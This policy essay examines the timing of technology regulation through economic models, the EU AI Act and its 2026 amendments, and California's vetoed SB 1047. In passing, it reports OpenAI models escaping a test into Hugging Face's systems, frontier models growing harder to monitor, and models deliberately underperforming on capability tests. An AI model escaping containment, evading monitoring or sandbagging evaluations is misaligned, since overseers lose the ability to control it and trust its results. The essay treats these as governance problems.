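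More uncertainty is not in itself a reason to act early. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage from $10–30 to $0–40, leaving the average unchanged, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. A government that waits can still adopt the policy if the damage turns out to be high, and can avoid paying for it if the damage turns out to be too low to justify it.

The value of waiting can be large. In Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the damage per ton of pollution changes continually, and the government should wait until a policy's expected benefits exceed its cost by some multiple. If the discount rate is 4 per cent and the damage figure typically moves by 20 per cent a year, his formula gives a multiple of 2. (*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* corrects the paper's treatment of a more complicated case but confirms this one.)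 The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than the irreversibility of the damage. Pindyck's models, though, leave much more room to wait than a sudden harm would, because pollution builds up slowly and a few more years of it add only a modest amount to the total.

### Slowing the technology while learning about it

Economists who model AI have concentrated on irreversibility. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have undiscovered harmful uses. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals them, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The more powerful the technology has become by then, the greater the damage. Society learns just by watching, since each year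 without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning in the sectors where misuse would do the least harm. In the illustration, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 per cent, it would take an average of 20 years to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

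Society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, for two reasons. A faster-improving technology would do more damage in a disaster, and its long-run gains are so large that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses when the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits.

Without regulation, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need to know a great deal about each one. Barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while leaving the others free, is a cruder policy but still better than doing nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that nobody knows the true values of the main quantities. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, and it would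 be a mistake to use them as a timetable.

The most important assumption is that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the opposite case, in which harms show up only through real use. The opposite case is Collingridge's information problem, and it can reverse the advice. Suppose there are two periods, and in each one using the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, a cost of 4. The planner counts the second period at 90 per cent of its value. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful and the planner can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because the first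 period also works as an experiment.

When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner who would otherwise adopt fully should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one who would otherwise refuse may do better to allow a little use in order to learn. Gans thinks learning in the lab works best where products behave in use much as they did in testing, as with drugs and building materials, and worst where the effects depend on how people respond. Lab tests can show whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they show much less about how years of chatbot use affect schooling.

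Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They also assume that the firm may know more than the regulator and cares less about the harm, or more about the gains, than society does. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator moves as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. This stops a reckless firm from going faster but lets a firm with private bad news go slower. No other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) contains a similar result for a regulatory sandbox, a limited space for trying out a product, whose boundary moves only when the regulator's own beliefs change. Both results require a regulator who can measure scale and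 revise the cap promptly, and prompt revision is hard when the cap is written into a statute.

### A two-period example

A legislature considering a bill usually faces a cruder choice between passing it now and waiting. A small example can include both irreversibilities. The technology is seriously harmful with probability p, and uncontrolled harm causes a loss of L. A rule passed now costs K and averts the whole loss. If the regulator waits and the technology is harmful, a clear warning comes in time with probability s. The regulator then imposes late control, which averts only a share r of the loss and costs mK, where m is above 1 because entrenchment has made control more expensive. If there is no warning, society bears the whole loss. If the technology is harmless, waiting costs nothing.

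Late control is worth imposing only if rL is greater than mK, so assume that it is. Acting now costs K whatever happens. When the technology is harmful, waiting costs (1 − r)L + mK if the warning comes and L if it doesn't. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

s[(1 − r)L + mK] + (1 − s)L = L(1 − sr) + smK.

The technology is harmful with probability p, so the expected cost of waiting is p times this amount. Acting now is better when K is smaller than that, which means when

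**p > K / [L(1 − sr) + smK].**

Let L be 100, K be 10, s be 0.8 and m be 2, and suppose late control averts 90 per cent of the loss. The denominator is then 28 + 16 = 44, and the threshold is 10/44, or about 23 per cent. At any p above 10 per cent, the rule would pass a cost-benefit test that compared it only with never acting. Between 10 and 23 per cent, waiting is better than adopting the rule now, even though the rule is better than never acting. At 15 per cent, never acting costs 15 on average, acting now costs 10 and waiting costs 6.6.

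The table shows how the threshold moves when the assumptions change. These numbers are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate about AI.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late control averts 90% of the loss | 10 | 44p | about 23% |
| Late control averts 30% | 10 | 92p | about 11% |
| Late control averts 90%; repeal recovers 80% of the rule's cost if the technology is harmless | 2 + 8p | 44p | about 6% |
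| Late control averts 90%; the early rule averts only half the loss | 10 + 50p | 44p | never |
| Late control averts 30%; the early rule averts only half the loss | 10 + 50p | 92p | about 24% |

When late control works badly, the threshold is close to that of the simple cost-benefit test, because there is little to gain from waiting for a warning that the regulator can hardly use. Recoverable costs make an even larger difference. In the calculation, the government repeals the rule if the technology proves harmless, which leaves a cost of only 2. If legislators repeal it only half the time, the threshold rises from 6 per cent to 15. The 180-day email rule suggests that even half the time may be optimistic.

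When late control averts 90 per cent of the loss, a badly aimed early rule that averts only half of it is worse than waiting even if harm is certain, since it costs 60, compared with 44 for waiting. If late control is also weak, the early rule can still be the better choice. So a critic who argues for waiting because a bill is poorly designed also needs some reason to believe that a later rule would work better.

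### What the example leaves out

The regulator in this example waits passively for a warning, but some rules produce information that makes a timely warning more likely. Suppose a law requiring companies to report dangerous incidents costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely warning from 80 to 95 per cent. If late control averts 90 per cent of the loss, the reporting law followed by late control does better than both plain waiting and the full rule whenever p is between about 10 and 27 per cent. If the chance of a warning without the law is only 50 per cent, the reporting law is better than plain waiting at any p above about 3 per cent. This is a reason to pass a reporting law early, and often also a reason to postpone the more expensive full rule.

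*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a policy along these lines. Governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend freely on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers. The paper argues that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. In the example, this spending raises both s and r. Raising s is worth more when r is high, because when the technology is harmful, a warning saves rL − mK. That is 70 if late control averts 90 per cent of the loss and only 10 if it averts 30 per cent. Governments that pay for better warnings will therefore gain little unless they also gain the power to act on them.

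The example also treats the early rule as fixed, although legislators or an agency might improve it. Suppose the rule that averts only half the loss can be extended after a warning, so that it averts 90 per cent. The extension costs a further 10, half the cost of starting late from nothing. Acting now is then better if p is above about 56 per cent, whereas without the extension it was never better. If repeal can also recover 80 per cent of the original cost when the technology is harmless, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The ability to correct a rule therefore favours acting early, and supporters of a foothold law are counting on this kind of improvement. But if a weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one, that favours waiting.

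If lobbying grows stronger over time, that is mostly a reason to act now. If companies become able to block late control half the time, even after a clear warning, the threshold falls from 23 per cent to 14. An industry can also make a warning less likely, as the lead industry did by controlling research on lead. But established firms that have already paid to comply with an early rule may like the burden it puts on newcomers. If they prevent the rule's repeal, its cost can no longer be recovered, which raises the threshold again.

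Catastrophes that leave no second chance strengthen the case for acting early. If late control is useless, waiting is the same as never acting, and the threshold is K/L, or 10 per cent. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a reason to expect late control of AI to be weak. When failures spread through connected systems, action that waits for full information may no longer work, just as closing a border does little once a pandemic is inside the country. The size of the loss matters even more. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold is 0.1 per cent when late control is useless and only about 0.4 per cent when it averts 90 per cent of the loss.

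With stakes this high, almost any non-zero probability seems to justify a rule, provided that the rule works and does not create other dangers. Winter and Bullock doubt that a rule would avoid creating other dangers. They point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restricted it.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much can depend on the first condition. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival does not catch up. It has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. A company that put all its computing power into safety would need about 17 of the 30 months allowed for development to make its final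 model safe enough. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is productive enough for a plan that does safety work first and then resumes development at the normal pace, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers would lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no one has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

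Finally, people disagree about p. A single regulator who finds 2 per cent and 40 per cent equally plausible can use the average, 21 per cent, but legislators who disagree with each other won't do that. Someone who believes 2 per cent will wait in every row of the table, while someone who believes 40 per cent will act in every row except the one where waiting is always better. Disagreement has no fixed effect on the answer, but it favours rules whose costs are recoverable, because these have a lower threshold for acting. A legislator who puts p at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 40 will vote differently if the threshold is 23 per cent, but both will vote to act if it is 6 per cent.

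Companies and regulators also disagree, which makes some rules work badly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator cannot observe what they believe. A tax on harm then doesn't deter developers enough, because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay no tax. They propose that the regulator first either allow release or require a trial with a limited number of users, and after a trial either allow wider release or order the product's withdrawal. They compare this with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, but the trial has to be large enough to reveal the harm and small enough that the regulator can still withdraw the product.

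## The EU AI Act: an early law and a changing technology

The European Union began writing its AI law in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot for anything serious. The technology has changed several times since, and the EU first amended the law in 2026. The AI Act is therefore a test of whether a government can correct an early rule at a reasonable cost, the condition that moved the threshold so much in the calculation above.

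### From uses to models

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It wanted to ban a few practices, impose strict duties on high-risk uses and require some openness about limited-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can have a loan and assisting in surgery among the high-risk uses.

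The scheme of risk classes assumed that an AI system has a purpose from which regulators can judge its danger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still working on the text. The model behind ChatGPT could write a poem, rank job applicants or help with a cyberattack, so it did not belong to any one risk class. A company that built a hiring tool on such a model would have been responsible for the tool without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

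Parliament and the Council responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legislators chose to identify such models by their training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was one of very few models then on sale that exceeded it.

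The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, a model that improved on GPT-4 by a different method from the one legislators had assumed when they set the threshold.

### Why a training threshold ages

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how OpenAI developed o1 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Many people had expected OpenAI's next model to be a much larger GPT-4 instead. The training taught o1 to reason at length before replying, and it did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and at writing code, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Google, DeepSeek and other developers soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote with SB 1047 in mind, a Californian bill with a training-compute threshold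 of 10^26 operations, but their argument applies equally to the EU's threshold.

A training threshold makes sense if the operations spent on training largely determine what a model can do. But o1's capability also depends on inference compute, the operations a model uses while answering, and it does better on many tasks when it runs for longer. Suppose one model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train and answers at once, while another took 5 × 10^24 and runs for ten minutes before answering. The Act presumes that the first has "high impact capabilities" and presumes nothing about the second, even if the second is better at breaking into computers. The developer could later let the second model run for an hour per answer without changing its training total.

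Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of capability for relatively few operations. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the stages after pretraining took 10 to 20 per cent. Small models also benefited. o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

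Total training compute has also become harder to count. A developer that uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations on pretraining is under the EU threshold if regulators count only pretraining. If later stages make up a fifth of the total, the full figure is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate training data with another model, or a training run that failed and had to restart, and whether training ever ends if a model goes on learning after release. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, settle part of this by counting pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. They leave out computation at the time of use, which has become more important.

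The EU threshold still picks out the largest developers fairly well. Grok-3 is far over it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set today. The threshold will more often cover too many models than too few, because models well behind the frontier also pass 10^25 and take up regulators' time. It is a poor guide to which of the largest developers' models are dangerous, and it may miss a small but dangerous model.

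### What the Commission can change by itself

The legislators had foreseen part of the problem. Under Article 51 of the Act, passing the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its test results and number of users. It can change the threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council.

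The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, kept this power and restated how it works. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution has three months to block a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect about half a year after the Commission adopts it, without Parliament or the Council voting for it.

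Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The code dates from July 2025, so its drafters already knew about reasoning models like o1. It is easy to revise partly because it has little legal force. Following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with following an official technical standard, where regulators start by assuming that the company complies. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

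Changing the risk classes or the starting dates, however, requires a new law, which the Commission must propose and both Parliament and the Council must pass.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's timetable slipped first. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies needed technical standards to tell them what the rules meant in practice. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce these by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement would be, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

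The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the text was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

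Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Rules for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators said that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. They did not say that the technology had made the high-risk categories obsolete.

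The delay will still have effects after the new dates, because the rules cover a system already on the market only if its developer significantly changes the design after they take effect. For example, the maker of a CV-ranking product launched in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to employers without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Each month of postponement lets companies put more exempt systems into use, which is a small, legally protected form of entrenchment.

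In the same law, Parliament and the Council softened a duty to train staff in "AI literacy", which had applied since February 2025. They also tightened the Act in one respect by banning systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. To justify the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, they cited the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024. The law also lists types of AI for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The list has an entry for "emerging" technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Commission can update the list by delegated act.

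The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, presented these changes as simplification that kept the main provisions and the risk-based approach. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) agrees that little of substance changed but sees that as the failure. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gained time without fixing this problem. For frontier models, the Omnibus left the 10^25 threshold and the duties of model developers unchanged.

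### Enforcement by December 2026

As a result, the chapter on general-purpose models, a late addition, took effect before the high-risk rules that were in the proposal from the start. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

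The powers arrived soon after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered security, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

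The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was still gathering information in late November. In an open letter, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to go further, with fines and removal from the market if necessary.

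The EU AI Act may not cover models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. This exemption is sensible for a hiring tool, which can't reject job applicants before it is released, but an AI agent with an internet connection can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

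### Leicht's moving target

Anton Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* uses the Act as its main example of a general problem. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that any ambitious AI law depends on a snapshot of how the technology works at the time. In his account, the EU's legislators repeatedly aimed at one approach only to find that developers had moved to another. He thinks nobody can yet tell which snapshots will stay accurate.

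Neither compute nor research papers give reliable early warning of the next change. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve almost any purpose and their owners can rent them out in portions, so a map of the world's data centres would not have revealed the turn to reasoning models. Papers can miss a change because a developer may first disclose a new method by selling a product that uses it.

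Regulators could also wait for effects on jobs, growth or safety, which works if those effects build up slowly. Leicht worries about a sudden jump, or a long period in which systems fall just short of some important ability and then gain it through a minor improvement. The most dangerous period might then be over before anyone had measured it. This is the information problem again, with the added difficulty that what regulators learn about one generation of AI may not apply to the next.

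Leicht considers two ways around it. Legislators can write rules that hold for any kind of AI, such as duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing. He supports these, but thinks they fall well short of what advanced AI will require. He also thinks making small requests is poor political strategy. Legislators can instead pass a rule that applies only once a condition is met, but it is hard to measure when that happens. If an expert panel decides, companies can't plan. If the decision depends on a set of tests, developers can train their models to the tests or have them deliberately underperform.

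He concludes that governments don't know enough for comprehensive regulation, though he opposes a ban on regulating and wants the simpler measures now.

The European record supports much of Leicht's account, but not quite all of it. The high-risk categories still made sense after general-purpose models arrived. A bank that uses a chatbot's underlying model to assess borrowers is still assessing borrowers, who have the same interest in a fair decision. The categories left a gap, which is a lesser fault than being wrong, and their rules were late because of standards bodies and national governments. The compute threshold fits Leicht's account far better than the categories do.

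His own snapshot has also held up reasonably well. In July 2025 he expected AI agents that work for long periods, are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and use a lot of compute as they run. The 2026 incidents involved agents. But a snapshot that stays accurate for a year is of little help to a legislature that takes more than three years to pass a law.

### Does the Act's record answer him?

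Defenders of the Act can reply that the EU amended it while it was in force. The amended law took about eight months from the Commission's proposal, compared with more than three years for the original. That is fast compared with the American email statute. However, most of the amendments gave relief to companies and governments that were not ready, and such amendments have organised supporters. The ban on nudification apps shows that the EU can also tighten the Act when a new harm is visible and few people will defend it. The EU has not yet shown that it can rewrite the basic test for a dangerous model as quickly.

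A better reply is that the Act gave the EU an office, legal powers and a flow of information that a government starting later would lack. If the EU had begun drafting only after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, it would have had a law by about March 2027 at the pace of the Omnibus. At the pace of the original Act, it would have had a law by late 2029 and enforcement against model developers two years after that. Because the Act was already in place, the EU could send binding questions within weeks of the incident.

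It is less certain how much those questions will reveal. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, including how much compute they used, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In terms of the two-period example, the Act has probably raised the chance of a timely warning. Whether it has made late control more effective depends on staffing and on how courts interpret the exemption for testing.

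Leicht could accept most of this reply, because he supports reporting duties and outside testing. He and the Act's defenders disagree mainly about the more detailed rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules might apply to developers whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their risky products change quickly. Only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more each, so a spending test would easily identify them. It would have covered OpenAI before and after o1, and regulators would not have had to decide whether o1-mini was large enough to count.

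This approach would also suit the incidents of 2026, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want the rules to cover all of a developer's activities, including its internal security. It would then matter less whether a model that escaped had reached the market. The Omnibus moves modestly in this direction by giving the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so that one regulator oversees both the model and the systems. The duties still apply to each system or model individually.

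A spending test would also become outdated, though probably more slowly. It would miss a small firm that found a much cheaper method, and a large developer might avoid it by splitting into smaller companies unless the law counted them together. Even with a test for which companies to regulate, legislators would have to decide what those companies must do, and Leicht's objection still applies to that decision.

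### What stayed and what moved

| Choice made by 2024 | Position after the Omnibus | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | New law; this one took about eight months |
| Eight banned practices | Nine, the last in effect since 2 December 2026 | New law |
| Risk classes defined by use | Kept | New law |
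| Duties attach to models and systems, not companies | Kept, with more supervision by a single office | New law |
| 10^25 operations as the sign of systemic risk | Kept | Delegated act, with three to six months for objections |
| Detailed practice for model developers | Set out in a code in 2025 | Revision of the code |

The earlier cases suggested that a rule is easier to correct when an agency can change it without the legislature. The Act only partly fits this pattern. Changing the starting dates required a vote in both institutions, and legislators acted in time because there was a known date after which companies across Europe would face an obligation they could not meet. Changing the threshold takes much less procedure, but there is no such deadline. As the threshold ages, the AI Office will have more models to supervise and may overlook a small dangerous one. Neither problem gives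 powerful groups much reason to demand a new threshold.

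## SB 1047: the California bill vetoed in 2024

Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The bill included a compute threshold and required officials to revise it every year so that it would not become outdated. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected partly to its design and partly to how early it came, and these objections need separate answers.

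### Whom the bill covered

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor counted a model as a "covered model" only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Developers were to make a reasonable estimate of the cost themselves.

A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out a gap, since fine-tuning seems to have counted only if the starting model was already over 10^26 operations. On that reading, a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would have been outside the bill, although its total was 1.2 × 10^26.

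In mid-2024 no known model met both of the bill's tests. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the compute needed to qualify. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, described the bill's targets as models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist". The bill was therefore close to a conditional rule, since its duties would matter only once somebody built a large enough model.

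### What developers would have had to do

The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as any comparably grave harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

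Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown requirement applied to every copy the developer controlled, but not to copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms, how it would allow for later modifications to the model, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted version and show the state's attorney general the full one on request.

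Under the bill, the developer also had to do three things before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

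The bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from January 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model had acted without a user's request or because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) had escaped. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model. "Very large" meant able, in theory, to perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to complete 10^26 operations in 11 to 12 days.

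The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained on $200 million of compute, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also have awarded damages or ordered a developer to stop.

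### What the amendments removed

The bill's regulator shrank with each version. In spring 2024, the bill created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. By June the division was to be part of the Government Operations Agency, under a board of five. Wiener removed the division in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the Government Operations Agency took over three of the division's tasks: updating the compute thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, now with nine members, would oversee that work.

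The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law. False certifications were no longer punishable as perjury. Developers could be fined only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, so failing to publish a protocol would not by itself have led to a fine. The bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the remedies a court could order. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training because, as Calvin writes, they might not be able to plan them that early. Wiener added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to reassure people who build on openly released models. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits Anthropic with some of the changes.

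Some late changes made the bill stricter. The final version would have required outside audits from 2026, while the June version would have required them from 2028. The final version would also have required developers to publish a version of their protocols, which the June version had them send to the regulator.

### The votes and the two camps

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 to 1, so opposition there had grown while Wiener made concessions.

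The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, amid concern that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

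The companies had therefore organised to fight or reshape the bill before any of them was known to have built a model it would cover. This resistance came earlier than Collingridge expected. Much of it came from firms that were already large, though most of their existing models were too small for the bill to cover.

### Newsom's objections: design or timing?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, first objected to the bill's compute threshold. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This objection concerns the bill's design rather than its timing, since it would apply equally to a size-based law passed ten years later. Legislators could have met it in 2024 by adding a test of what a model can do. The objection is partly right, since o1-mini,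 released in the month of the veto, was small but capable.

But Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models is a weak reason for having no law at all. A law that covers some dangerous models is better than one that covers none, unless the false sense of security does real damage, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would. California could have started with the largest models and added others later, as supporters of a foothold law expect to do.

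Newsom also objected to the bill's design. He wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The EU began with the use-based approach he seems to have preferred, which did not cover general-purpose models. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability even if nearly all its customers use it to answer emails. Newsom's argument works for unfair hiring or misuse of medical records, but SB 1047 did not address those harms. Its duties applied to the model as a whole, rather than to individual functions, and concerned the most serious harms anyone could cause with it.

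Newsom's demand for evidence is about timing. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a data-based study of where their capabilities are heading. He mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk assessments by state agencies. This is the information problem, and it is a weak objection to the threshold, because a rule that covers almost no existing models imposes little burden while researchers study the next ones. It is a stronger objection to the duty to judge whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties, because nobody in 2024 had a reliable test for that. Lawmakers partly acknowledged this in the August amendment on testing.

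Newsom also wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology. This is a question of corrigibility in Collingridge's sense. The bill's yearly updates partly addressed it, but Newsom did not mention them.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he accepted that California might have to act alone. Like the Surgeon General's committee in 1926, he was counting on evidence to arrive in time. But he did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide that, so a governor could go on waiting indefinitely.

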